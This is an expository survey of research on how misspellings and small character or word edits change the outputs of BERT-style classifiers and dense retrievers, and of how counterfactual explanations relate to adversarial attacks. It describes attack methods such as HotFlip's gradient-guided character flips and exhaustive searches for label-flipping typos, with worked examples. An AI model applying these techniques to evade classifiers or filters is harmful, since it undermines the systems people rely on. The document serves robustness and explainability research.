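BERT's tokenizer has a single token for "information". If two letters are swapped to make "infromation", the word is no longer in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". BERT then receives four embeddings instead of one, and none of them is close to the embedding for "information". Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) give this example in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*. They also misspelled one word in each of 6,975 search queries, which had seven tokens on average. The misspelling changed the tokens in every query, and in 77 percent of the queries it changed two or three tokens.

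Newer tokenizers behave similarly. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" with a third s becomes "ass" and "sembly". A common misspelling may not be split this way. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built from web pages may well have a token for "teh". They trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers and found that a model reading individual bytes was substantially more robust to changes like these than models with standard subword tokenizers.

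In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared random character errors with randomly deleted words in nine embedding models. At the same error rate, character errors changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much. The rates are not quite equivalent, because at 10 percent a five-letter word has a 41 percent chance of containing an error but only a 10 percent chance of being deleted. The models' scores on judging sentence similarity fell roughly as $e^{-k\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. For deleted words, $k$ was about 1.5 in every model, so at a rate of 10 percent the models kept about 86 percent of their score. For character errors, $k$ ranged from 5.7 to 8.7 across models, so they kept between 42 and 57 percent.

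Tao and colleagues attribute the spread between models largely to the tokenizers, which break the same misspelling into different pieces. This matters for explanations because a typo that flips one classifier's prediction may have no effect on another that has learned the same task equally well.

### How models repair a broken word

A language model can partly undo the damage. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that the early and middle layers collect information from a word's pieces into its last piece and recover a representation of the whole word. For example, a model can recover "unhappiness" from "un", "h" and "appiness". For 23 percent of the words with several tokens, the researchers could never read the whole word from the last piece. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes two stages. Attention first passes on a signal from the earlier pieces, and the next part of the layer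 then combines it with the embedding of the current piece. That study used correctly spelled words that the researchers had split artificially, so its findings may not apply to misspellings.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) tested how misspellings affect a model's ability to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers kept only definitions that a model had answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. "Young" might become "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, still answered 86 percent correctly, and the largest, with 27 billion, answered 95 percent.

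They also looked for neurons that respond to typos but not to correctly spelled words split into the same number of tokens, such as "y" and "oung". Switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons that responded most specifically to typos lowered the small model's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86 to 73 percent. It also lowered accuracy on correct definitions from 100 to 84 percent, so these neurons evidently do more than repair spelling.

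### HotFlip and the letter in "mood"

A character-level network has no tokenizer, but it is also sensitive to spelling. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (*HotFlip*, 2017) studied one that classified news items as world, sports, business, or science and technology. The network computes each word's embedding from overlapping windows of characters, so changing one letter changes the result for every window that contains it.

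HotFlip searches for character changes that make the classifier wrong. With an alphabet of 70 symbols, a news item of 200 characters allows 13,800 single substitutions, and testing each one would take a separate run of the classifier. HotFlip instead estimates all their effects from one gradient and keeps the ten most promising partial edits at each step. It treats an insertion as a series of substitutions. For example, it turns "you" into "yoTu" by replacing "u" with "T" and the empty position after it with "u". It rejects any change that produces a word in the classifier's vocabulary, because that is more likely to alter the meaning.

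One item reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labelled it world news with 57 percent confidence. After HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labelled it science and technology with 95 percent confidence.

Most items needed more than one change. HotFlip was allowed to change up to 10 percent of an item's characters and changed 4.18 percent on average, or about eight in an item of 200. Within this limit, it made the model give a wrong label with at least 90 percent confidence for more than 90 percent of the items. The edits barely affected people's accuracy in sorting the items, which had a median of 87.5 percent for the originals and 85.7 percent for the edited versions.

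Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked at the changed words' nearest neighbours among the classifier's word embeddings. In the cases they list, the original word was not among the five nearest. "Loral", made from "local", was closest to "moral" and "coral", and "pas!t" was closest to "pasturing" and "pasture". The classifier may thus treat a misspelled word as a different word.

Training the classifier on HotFlip's edits reduced HotFlip's success rate only from 98 to 69 percent. It also lowered the classifier's error rate on unedited news from 8.3 to 7.7 percent.

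### One misspelling in a film review

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested a BERT classifier that sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative ones. They allowed four kinds of edit:

- swapping two neighbouring letters
- dropping a letter
- replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard
- adding a letter.

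The researchers kept the first and last letters of each word the same, because people can usually still read a word when only its inner letters change. They also left very common words and words of fewer than four letters unchanged. They tried every permitted edit of a sentence until one changed the label, so the accuracies below are for the worst typo they could find rather than a typical one.

| Permitted edits | BERT, one edit | BERT, two edits | With word recognition, one edit | With word recognition, two edits |
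|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 64.1% | 47.4% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Drop | 59.2% | 39.9% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Keyboard | 54.3% | 34.9% | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Add | 46.2% | 26.4% | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Any of the four | 45.8% | 24.6% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

BERT's accuracy was 90.3 percent without edits, and one edit of any kind could flip about half of its correct predictions. Adding a letter is the most damaging edit, probably because there are the most ways to do it. In "beautiful", there are 6 ways to swap adjacent inner letters and 7 ways to delete an inner letter, but 208 ways to insert one of the 26 letters.

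Surprisingly, an older kind of classifier, which looks up whole words and treats every unknown word alike, lost only about 21 points to the worst single edit, less than half of BERT's loss. The number of choices also explains this result. All the nonsense versions of "beautiful" become the same input to the older classifier, while BERT's tokenizer splits them in different ways, which gives a search many more inputs to try.

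Pruthi and colleagues added a separate model that guesses the intended words before the classifier gets them. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters no longer does any harm. If the model can't identify a word, it substitutes the neutral word "a". This defence raised accuracy under the worst single edit from 45.8 to 75.0 percent, but lowered accuracy on unedited reviews by two points. Against the same edits, an ordinary spell checker achieved 67.0 percent, and training BERT on misspelled reviews only 47.0 percent.

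A more accurate recogniser protected the classifier slightly less. When the researchers replaced the neutral word with the guess of a second recogniser trained on more reviews, the share of wrongly recognised words fell from 10.6 to 6.9 percent, but the classifier's accuracy under the worst edit also fell slightly, to 73.0 percent. Different misspellings of a word now led to different guesses, which gave the search for the worst edit more inputs to choose from.

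### Spelling errors in current language models

HotFlip's classifier and the original BERT are old models, and ordinary typos affect newer ones much less. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It imitated human typing errors using the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. With about one typo for every ten words, the average scores of the instruction-tuned models fell by 3.7 to 9.9 percent of their original values. The largest Gemma model lost the least and the smallest lost the most.

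The effect of typos also depends on the task. Qwen's accuracy on natural language inference hardly changed with one typo per ten words, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from about 40 to 27 percent with seven typos per ten words. Typos in English did relatively little harm. Gemma's average English score rose by 2 percent with one typo per ten words, while its Bengali score fell by 10.6 percent.

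Realistic typos are also easier for models to handle than arbitrary ones. With seven typos per ten words, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters solved 38.8 percent of the mathematics problems when the typos followed the keyboard layout, and 12.0 percent when they didn't. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained realistic typos.

In *LiteToken*, which perturbed single words in questions, the losses were smaller still: 1.78 percent for Qwen3-8B and 0.98 percent for Qwen3-32B.

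These results don't show that the worst single typo has become harmless. Zhao and colleagues inserted typos at random, whereas Pruthi and colleagues searched for the one that would change the label. A random typo usually falls on a word that doesn't matter much. A fair comparison between generations of models would require running the exhaustive search on a current model and counting how many film reviews change label.

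### Misspelled search queries

The research group Webis (2024) reports that 26 percent of search queries contain a typo. Typos are a particular problem for *dense retrievers*, retrieval models that compare embeddings, because a query has few other words to make up for a misspelled one.

Zhuang and Zuccon measured the effect on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. A query scores 1 if the highest-ranked relevant passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. The table gives the average score over all queries. BM25 is a traditional keyword method that matches whole words.

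| Retriever | Correct queries | One typo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.095 | 49% |
| BERT | 0.325 | 0.136 | 58% |
| CharacterBERT | 0.327 | 0.159 | 51% |
| BERT with self-teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 | 31% |
| CharacterBERT with self-teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 19% |

CharacterBERT builds one embedding per word from its letters, so the misspelling "infromation" remains a single unit. In self-teaching, the retriever scores passages for a correct query and a misspelled copy, and learns to make the misspelled query's scores match those of the correct one.

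The tokenizer seems to be only part of the problem, though Zhuang and Zuccon call it the root cause. BERT's losses grew with the number of tokens a typo changed, which is good evidence that the tokenizer contributes. But replacing the tokenizer alone reduced the loss by only 7 percentage points, while self-teaching alone reduced it by 27. A retriever trained on few misspelled queries apparently handles them badly even if words aren't split into smaller tokens.

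The remaining gap has been hard to close by training. In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) also trained the retriever to keep queries with different meanings apart, so that it would be less likely to confuse a misspelled query with a different one. This raised CharacterBERT's score on misspelled queries to 0.288, against 0.332 on correctly spelled ones. Correcting the query first works better. Zhuang and Zuccon's ordinary BERT retriever scored 0.303 on misspelled queries that had first passed through Microsoft's commercial spell checker.

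Newer retrievers built on large language models lose less ranking quality to misspellings than older retrievers do, though some still lose a lot. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, misspelled one word per query. On MS MARCO, the ranking quality of Contriever, an older BERT-style retriever, fell by about 42 percent. Three general-purpose retrievers built on language models lost only 6 to 12 percent, but two specialised for complex reasoning lost about 27 percent. *Lost in Decoding?* (2026) similarly reports losses of 41 to 48 percent for older retrievers and 18 to 26 percent for recent dense ones.

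In Li and colleagues' test, the general-purpose retrievers did worse when a word was replaced with a synonym than when one was misspelled. On MS MARCO, synonyms lowered ranking quality by 22 to 27 percent across all models. Some of this loss is due to poor synonyms, as when the program changed "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". Even so, the result suggests that spelling is no longer the main weakness of the better retrievers.

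Retrieval errors can also lead to wrong answers. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems in which a language model answers questions using retrieved passages. With Contriever as the retriever and Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, spelling errors lowered accuracy on one set of questions from 37.6 to 23.0 percent. The language model also receives the misspelled question, so retrieval errors may not cause the whole drop.

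Matching letters directly works well for names. Six of the eight overlapping three-letter pieces in "Montgomery" also occur in "Montegomery". *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) uses this misspelling as an example of what a dense retriever may miss. Letter matching misses pairs like "OKC" and "Oklahoma City", which have no three-letter pieces in common but have close embeddings. The paper therefore combines both methods.

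### What a changed letter can explain

Suppose a classifier labels "I loved the movie" positive but "I lovved the movie" negative. This could happen for at least three reasons, and a developer can test for each.

The classifier may depend on the word "loved", and adding the extra v may have the same effect as deleting the word. In that case, deleting it or misspelling it in other ways should usually flip the label too. The explanation is then the same as one SEDC would give by deleting words.

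If "lovved" flips the label but "lovd" and "loveed" do not, the particular string matters. It may be close to a negative word, as "loral" was to "moral", or one of its tokens may be associated with negative reviews. To test whether the split causes the flip, the developer can use Tsuji and colleagues' control, giving the classifier the correctly spelled "loved" split into "lo" and "ved". If the label flips again, the misspelling was not the cause.

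These findings are useful to anyone who has to make a classifier reliable. A search team might learn that its retriever fails on misspelled product names and put a spell checker in front of it. Character edits can reveal such faults that word-level editors can't, because those editors normally propose only correctly spelled words.

The edit is much less helpful for explaining why a review counts as positive. Readers have no reason to think that "lovved" makes a review negative. When Pruthi and colleagues checked 50 reviews that BERT had misclassified because of a typo, the sentiment was still clear in 48. "mooP" also doesn't explain why the Soweto item was world news rather than science and technology, because it doesn't make the item any more scientific.

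An example from Pruthi and colleagues shows how easily a reader can invent a reason for a changed label. BERT labels the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" positive. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" makes the label negative, and so does changing "downbeat" to "dwnbeat". A reader who saw only the first change might conclude that the label changed because the typo damaged a word of praise and left "relentless" and "darkness" intact. By that reasoning, the second typo should have left the label positive, because it damages a gloomy word.

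Some one-character edits don't have this problem. When MiCE changed a reviewer's "7/10" to "4/10", it replaced a single character, and it's easy to see why a lower rating might make a review negative. The same is true of a change from "now" to "not". Studies of typos tend to leave such edits out. HotFlip rejects changes that produce known words, and Zhao and colleagues' program doesn't change numbers. An editor meant for explanation could instead accept a character change only if the result is a word or number that a reader would recognise.

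## How word substitution and rewriting compare on the same test

Flip rates are hard to compare across editors when they come from different classifiers and texts. McAleese and Keane therefore ran five editors on the same 1,000 texts for each of two tasks, with a BERT classifier trained for each task. In SST-2, the classifier labels short sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

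CLOSS and HotFlip (in Pope and Fern's version) substitute whole tokens. Polyjuice and the two versions of FIZLE write new text. Both FIZLE versions use GPT-4-Turbo. Higher similarity and lower perplexity are better.

| Editor | SST-2: flip rate | SST-2: similarity | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: similarity | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
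| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| FIZLE, one step | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, two steps | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |

CLOSS flips almost every prediction on both tasks. FIZLE comes fairly close on film reviews and has a much lower perplexity, but it fails on most of the QNLI texts. Its similarity of 0.85 on QNLI with two steps doesn't show that it edits well, because the score includes failed edits, and about three quarters of the edits failed.

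McAleese and Keane suggest that on tasks like QNLI an editor can't always tell which words matter without the classifier's gradients. This is plausible, because Pope and Fern found that their QNLI classifier relied on words shared by the question and passage. GPT-4-Turbo presumably edits the meaning, so it may turn a good answer into a wrong one while leaving most of the shared words in place. If the classifier then keeps its label, the edit counts as a failure, even though it has exposed a fault in the classifier.

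### Why substitution raises perplexity and rewriting can lower it

A substituted word has to fit a sentence that someone wrote around a different word. Suppose each of the ten tokens in a sentence has a probability of 1/50, so the perplexity is 50. An editor replaces one token with another whose probability is 1/5,000, and the probability of the next token, which followed naturally from the old word, drops to 1/500. The perplexity rises to about 100. A second swap of this kind raises it to about 200.

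A language model that rewrites the sentence can also choose the surrounding words. If it replaces five of the ten original tokens with common ones that each have a probability of 1/10, the perplexity falls to about 22. This is how Polyjuice can have both the lowest similarity and the lowest perplexity on SST-2.

McAleese and Keane describe a trade-off in which more substitutions go with higher perplexity, while for editors that write new text, more change tends to go with lower perplexity. Their averages only partly match this pattern. On SST-2, HotFlip changes less than CLOSS but has higher perplexity, probably because it picks replacements without checking whether they fit. On QNLI, Polyjuice changes more than one-step FIZLE but also has higher perplexity.

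The length of the text also affects the scores. In a text of 50 tokens, the first swap in the example would raise the perplexity only from 50 to 57. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* that short texts tend to have higher perplexity, so the gap between CLOSS's scores on SST-2 (489) and QNLI (102) is weak evidence of how natural its edits are. They also found that repeating a passage lowers perplexity and that punctuation can change it a lot. The effect of punctuation may have helped FIZLE's scores, because McAleese and Keane converted the original texts to lower case, and GPT-4-Turbo may have put capitals and full stops back in.

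Predictable text gets a better perplexity score, so a bland rewrite can do better than a vivid original. Researchers still often measure perplexity with GPT-2, a model from 2019. *FitCF* (2025), which guides a prompted model with lists of important words, uses GPT-2, and so do Wang and colleagues in their study of iFlip.

### Unequal conditions

The two substitution methods could use the classifier's gradients and test many candidates on it, while FIZLE's language model was limited to one edit. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of substituting words from the effect of access to the classifier.

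CLOSS and HotFlip could change at most 30 percent of the tokens, while the other editors had no such limit. This makes CLOSS's flip rate more impressive, but its similarity less so. McAleese and Keane also used the simpler version of CLOSS that doesn't move the embeddings, which produces fewer flips but lower perplexity.

HotFlip may have done badly on SST-2 partly because it kept only 15 partial edits at a time, while Pope and Fern's search kept 100. Polyjuice was also at a disadvantage. On SST-2 it used only the control code for negation, and on QNLI it often returned only a question, so a program had to add the answer sentence back.

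The gap between the two FIZLE prompts on SST-2, 88 against 85 percent, is barely larger than expected by chance with 1,000 texts. The gaps between CLOSS and the prompted model on QNLI are far too large to be due to chance. No editor in the comparison changed single characters, but a misspelling would presumably score very well on character distance and badly on perplexity.

### What happens when a prompted model can test its drafts

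In *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) gave language models two kinds of information about the classifier, separately and together. In CGG, one of the methods compared with iFlip, the prompt lists the words with the largest gradients. In CGV, which needs no gradients, the language model writes several edits and the classifier labels them. A program then keeps the successful edit closest to the original, or the closest failed edit if none succeeds.

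The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and for MiCE. The texts were full IMDB reviews and sentence pairs for natural language inference, and changes are counted in tokens.

| Editor | Reviews: flipped | Reviews: changes | Reviews: perplexity | Pairs: flipped | Pairs: changes | Pairs: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 62 | 85% | 5.6 | 100 |
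| Llama, no guidance | 93% | 46.2 | 46 | 45% | 5.3 | 51 |
| Llama with important words (CGG) | 94% | 45.4 | 56 | 40% | 4.4 | 58 |
| Llama with tested drafts (CGV) | 99% | 34.6 | 48 | 84% | 3.7 | 55 |
| Llama with both | 100% | 32.7 | 55 | 73% | 3.3 | 59 |

Without guidance, the language model falls behind on sentence pairs, as FIZLE did on QNLI. Once it can test its drafts, it nearly matches MiCE's flip rate with smaller edits and lower perplexity. This newer comparison therefore changes the ordering, because a prompted model no longer has to give up validity for fluency. It didn't include CLOSS or HotFlip, so it doesn't show whether the prompted model would also match them on QNLI.

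The gain comes from trying repeatedly, not from gradients. The program chose from 5 drafts per review and 10 per sentence pair. If each draft had an independent 45 percent chance of success, 10 drafts would flip 99.7 percent of the pairs. The actual rate was 84 percent, which suggests that for some pairs, almost nothing the model tends to write would work.

The word lists raised the share of important words that the models changed in sentence pairs from at most 40 percent to between 70 and 75 percent. But for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, edits that changed at least half of these words flipped fewer predictions than other edits did. Sometimes the model only substituted a synonym, as when GPT-4o-mini changed "take a look" to "take a glance". The words that support the old label also aren't necessarily the best ones to change to create evidence for a new one.

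Nguyen and colleagues found that the high flip rates depend on the classifier being accurate, because the language models rely on what they have learned about positive and negative text. Testing the drafts ensures that an edit changes the classifier's label, but the drafts may not include the strange edits that would reveal the classifier's own quirks.

### People as a point of comparison

*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), an earlier benchmark, compared automatic editors with people who had rewritten the same texts to reverse their true labels. The table shows the results for 488 film reviews. GBDA is a gradient-based adversarial attack designed to keep the text fluent, and Llama 2 was given a prompt with one example. The last column is the average of ChatGPT's ratings for grammar, cohesiveness and fluency, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

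| Editor | Flipped | Tokens changed | Perplexity | ChatGPT's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 52 | 2.93 |
| Experts | 81% | 29.3 | 56 | 2.96 |
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 62 | 2.77 |
| GBDA | 97% | 46.1 | 84 | 2.30 |
| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 45 | 2.27 |
| Llama 2 | 70% | 73.9 | 41 | 3.14 |

People flipped fewer predictions than MiCE, but this doesn't make them worse editors, because they wrote their edits without the classifier, while MiCE can keep trying until the classifier changes its label. The classifier gets 11 percent of reviews wrong, so some of the human edits probably failed because of its mistakes.

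*Truth or Twist?* (2025) tests in a user study which models are suitable judges of whether an edit has changed the label. This question matters for training data but not for explanations.

Llama 2's text did better than text written by people on both automatic measures of fluency, perplexity and ChatGPT's ratings. The two measures conflicted on CREST, which had the second-lowest perplexity but the lowest ChatGPT rating. A second language model, Mistral-7B, ranked the editors much as ChatGPT did, but this shows only that the two models rate text similarly. The benchmark didn't include ratings by people.

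The flip rate also doesn't measure how decisively an edit changes the output. In CEval, the classifier gave most edited reviews a probability close to 0 or 1, whether people or programs had written them. Only MiCE produced a noticeable number of edits with a probability near 0.5, as expected from an editor that searches for the smallest successful change. MiCE's edits are therefore more informative about where the boundary lies, though a small further change might reverse the label again.

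### Feeding an editor its own output

Distance scores can rank editors, but they don't show whether a smaller edit was available. The test by Filandrianos and colleagues, which feeds an editor its own output, gives some evidence on this. If $x_0$ is the original, $x_1$ the edit and $x_2$ the edit of the edit, the editor's *inconsistency* is

$$\text{inc} = \max\big(0,\; d(x_1, x_2) - d(x_0, x_1)\big)$$

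where $d$ counts changed words. An editor that changes 10 words on the way out and 25 on the way back scores 15. If it changes 4 on the way back, it scores 0, but this doesn't prove that 4 was the minimum.

The test covered MiCE, Polyjuice and TextFooler, an attack program that replaces words with near-synonyms. The table shows the average inconsistency of the first return trip and the flip rates for reviews at the first and ninth steps.

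| Editor | Inconsistency, reviews | Inconsistency, newsgroup posts | Flipped, step 1 | Flipped, step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | 0.86 | 11.11 | 100% | 86% |
| Polyjuice | 6.21 | 0.99 | 87% | 97% |
| TextFooler | 0.01 | 0.04 | 62% | 79% |

MiCE's perfect flip rate evidently depends on the texts it edits. Its low inconsistency on reviews is also misleading, because the average over the first two return trips is 5.95 excess words, which means the second trip has about 11. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that MiCE leaves traces of the original opinion in the text, which make it easy to return to the original label and hard to leave it again.

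The high figure for newsgroup posts is hard to interpret because MiCE targets one particular topic, while the other two editors accept any change of label. If MiCE targets a third topic when it edits the changed post again, the original post is no longer a valid answer, so a larger edit doesn't prove that it missed a smaller one.

Two differences may help explain why Polyjuice reached 87 percent here but 35 percent in McAleese and Keane's test. Filandrianos and colleagues generated many versions of each text and chose the smallest one that flipped the prediction. Polyjuice also often succeeded by deleting most of the review. In 83 percent of the first two steps on reviews, it erased more than 70 percent of the text, and the average length fell from 204 tokens to 29. A reader learns very little from such an edit, even if the remaining text is fluent.

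TextFooler is the most consistent editor because it can only replace words one for one with near-synonyms, so reversing a change rarely takes a much larger edit than making it. The same restriction prevents it from changing "loved" to "hated".

The change in perplexity under repeated editing also depended on which model computed it. After nine steps, MiCE's reviews were slightly less predictable for ordinary GPT-2 but more predictable for a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews.

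### What readers make of the edits

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), which Keane co-wrote, criticises researchers for calling their explanations plausible on intuition alone. It finds no concrete evidence that people consider a counterfactual more plausible when it is closer to the original. McAleese and Keane's comparison doesn't provide this evidence either, since no readers took part in it.

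Dobiczek asked people to rate edits of sentences from the US Federal Reserve's communications. A classifier labelled the sentences hawkish (leaning towards higher interest rates), dovish (towards lower ones) or neutral. Native English speakers rated edits of 100 sentences for fluency. Nine central bank employees rated edits of five sentences for fluency and plausibility, which covered whether the edit suited both the subject and the new label. RELITC fills gaps in the sentence, while PPLM keeps only the first few words and writes a new continuation, steered by a classifier. All ratings are out of 5.

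| Editor | Flipped | Perplexity | Fluency, native speakers | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELITC | 74% | 101 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |
| Polyjuice | 34% | 91 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| PPLM | 51% | 37 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |

Perplexity ranks the three editors in the reverse order of the fluency ratings. This is partly because PPLM's length limit often cut its text off mid-sentence, which bothered readers but barely affects perplexity. Across all the edits that the native speakers rated, the correlation between fluency and perplexity was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between fluency and edit distance was −0.21, so smaller edits tended to read better, but only weakly. The experts' plausibility ratings showed no significant correlation with edit distance, but there were too few ratings to rule one out.

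The experts gave low plausibility ratings for different reasons. They complained that some of Polyjuice's edits didn't change the sentiment. RELITC's edits were fluent but misused technical terms. For example, RELITC changed "measures of inflation compensation remained low" to "measures of inflation unemployment remained low", whereas Polyjuice changed "low" to "high".

Gilo and Markovitch had people rate the plausibility of 50 film-review sentences and TCE-SEARCH's edits of them. The originals averaged 3.66 and the edits 3.33. Even real sentences don't get perfect ratings, so the edits are better judged against the originals' average than against the top of the scale.

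An implausible edit may be more useful than a plausible one, since a developer may learn more about the classifier from an odd phrase such as "inflation unemployment" than from sensibly changing "low" to "high". Neither Dobiczek's survey nor iFlip's user study tested whether people predict a classifier's labels better after seeing the edits.

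## When an edit is an explanation and when it is an attack

Ebrahimi and colleagues built HotFlip to make classifiers fail, but Pope and Fern used it to explain classifiers' decisions. *SparCAssist* (Zhang, Setty and Anand, 2022) also uses it to produce counterfactuals, which people inspect for signs that a model isn't ready for use.

The same program can produce both attacks and explanations because each is a small change to the input that changes the output. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) attributes the confusion between them to their solving the same optimisation problem. That problem doesn't include the true label, so the model can be right or wrong about the edited text. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged the overlap when they proposed counterfactual explanations, and described the output of one well-known attack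 as "a counterfactual by a different name".

### When both searches return the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared explanation methods with attacks mathematically. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and changes its label when the score crosses 0. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, takes the shortest step to that boundary:

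$$\delta_{\text{attack}} = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

With squared distance and a target score of 0, Wachter and colleagues' method takes the step

$$\delta_{\text{explanation}} = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2 + 1/\lambda}\, w$$

Here $\lambda$ is again the weight on reaching the target. Both steps go in the direction of $w$, so they change the same variables in the same proportions. They differ only in length, and the difference vanishes as $\lambda$ grows.

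For example, let $w$ be (3, 4) and the score −5. DeepFool changes the two variables by 0.6 and 0.8. The explanation method changes them by 0.30 and 0.40 when $\lambda = 0.04$, by 0.58 and 0.77 when $\lambda = 1$, and by 0.60 and 0.80, to two decimals, when $\lambda = 100$. The solver raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target, so it ends at almost the same point as the DeepFool attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack moves the input by $c\,w$, and the attacker can choose $c$ to reach the same point.

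Where the results differ, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive upper bounds on the distance between them. The bounds are tighter when the original score is close to the target, which suggests that the methods agree most on inputs near the decision boundary. The bounds are looser when the score changes steeply with the input. They assume a linear model, so for a neural network the researchers use a linear approximation around each input.

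They also compare an explanation method and an attack that both search the compressed representation inside a generative model, which can produce realistic new inputs. The two have the same objective if they share the generative model and may change every variable. Their results are then at most $L(r_1 + r_2)$ apart, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances each method moved in the representation and $L$ is the largest factor by which the generative model can stretch a distance. If $L$ is 2 and the methods moved 0.5 and 0.7, the results differ by at most 2.4.

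The bounds held in all the experiments on income, bail and credit records. On the income and bail records, the researchers also ranked the variables by how much each method changed them. When an explanation method and an attack searched in the same way, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.90 to 1.00. The average was often 0.6 to 0.9 when one method changed the input directly and the other used a generative model. A method's results apparently depend more on how it searches than on whether its designers meant it to explain or to attack.

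The proofs don't carry over directly to text, because words are discrete and can't be changed by a fractional amount. But HotFlip ranks its swaps by the same kind of linear approximation, so the purpose of the search is unlikely to distinguish explanations from attacks in text either.

### Distance and possible worlds

Wachter and colleagues still saw two differences between attacks and counterfactual explanations. The first is the distance measure. Attacks on images usually change many pixels very slightly, whereas a useful explanation changes only a few variables. The second is whether the edited input belongs to a possible world. For the philosopher David Lewis, "if S had happened, Q would have happened" is true when Q happens in the closest possible world where S does. An attacked image tends to lie slightly outside the range of real images, so it may not belong to any possible world.

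Browne and Swift reject both answers. Some attacks change only one pixel, the sparsest possible change, and often still produce a wrong label. Attacked images also exist in the real world, since people have printed them, photographed the prints with poor cameras and fooled classifiers with the photographs.

For text, the possible-worlds condition would presumably require an edit that someone could have written. *LIME-LLM* (2026) applies a similar requirement to LIME, which removes random words to measure their importance. It argues that the resulting broken texts make explanations unstable and misleading, and uses a language model to write fluent variants instead. But the condition still allows typos, because people often make them.

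Attacks can also be fluent, so fluency does not show that an edit is an explanation. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) describes one that uses language models to make its text natural while pushing the classifier towards a wrong label.

A distance measure closer to human judgements of meaning wouldn't help much either. A perfect one would put "I lovved the movie" at distance zero from "I loved the movie" and "I hated the movie" far away, so a search for the closest edit would be even more likely to return the misspelling. Freiesleben similarly argues that attacked images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure should place them close together.

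Others distinguish explanations from attacks by what people want from the edit. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) argues that the two terms aren't interchangeable because attackers want a change that nobody notices and often want the model to be highly confident in its error. Freiesleben replies that aims vary from user to user. Someone may request an explanation to deceive the system, and a developer may run an attack to understand it. If aims defined the difference, whether "I lovved the movie" was an attack or an explanation would depend on whether a spammer or a developer found it.

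### Whether the edited units mean anything

Browne and Swift argue that an explanation has to change something meaningful to people, such as income or body-mass index. A counterfactual showing that a hiring decision depended on the applicant's race explains the decision, even if it only justifies ignoring the result. But deep networks often work on raw data, such as pixels, letters, sound samples and bits. Telling people that a picture counts as a building because of how red one pixel is doesn't help them.

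Browne and Swift conclude that explanation requires semantics, meaning the relation between a sign and what it stands for. If researchers could learn what a network's internal units respond to, they could write counterfactuals about those units instead. In Browne and Swift's invented example, a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

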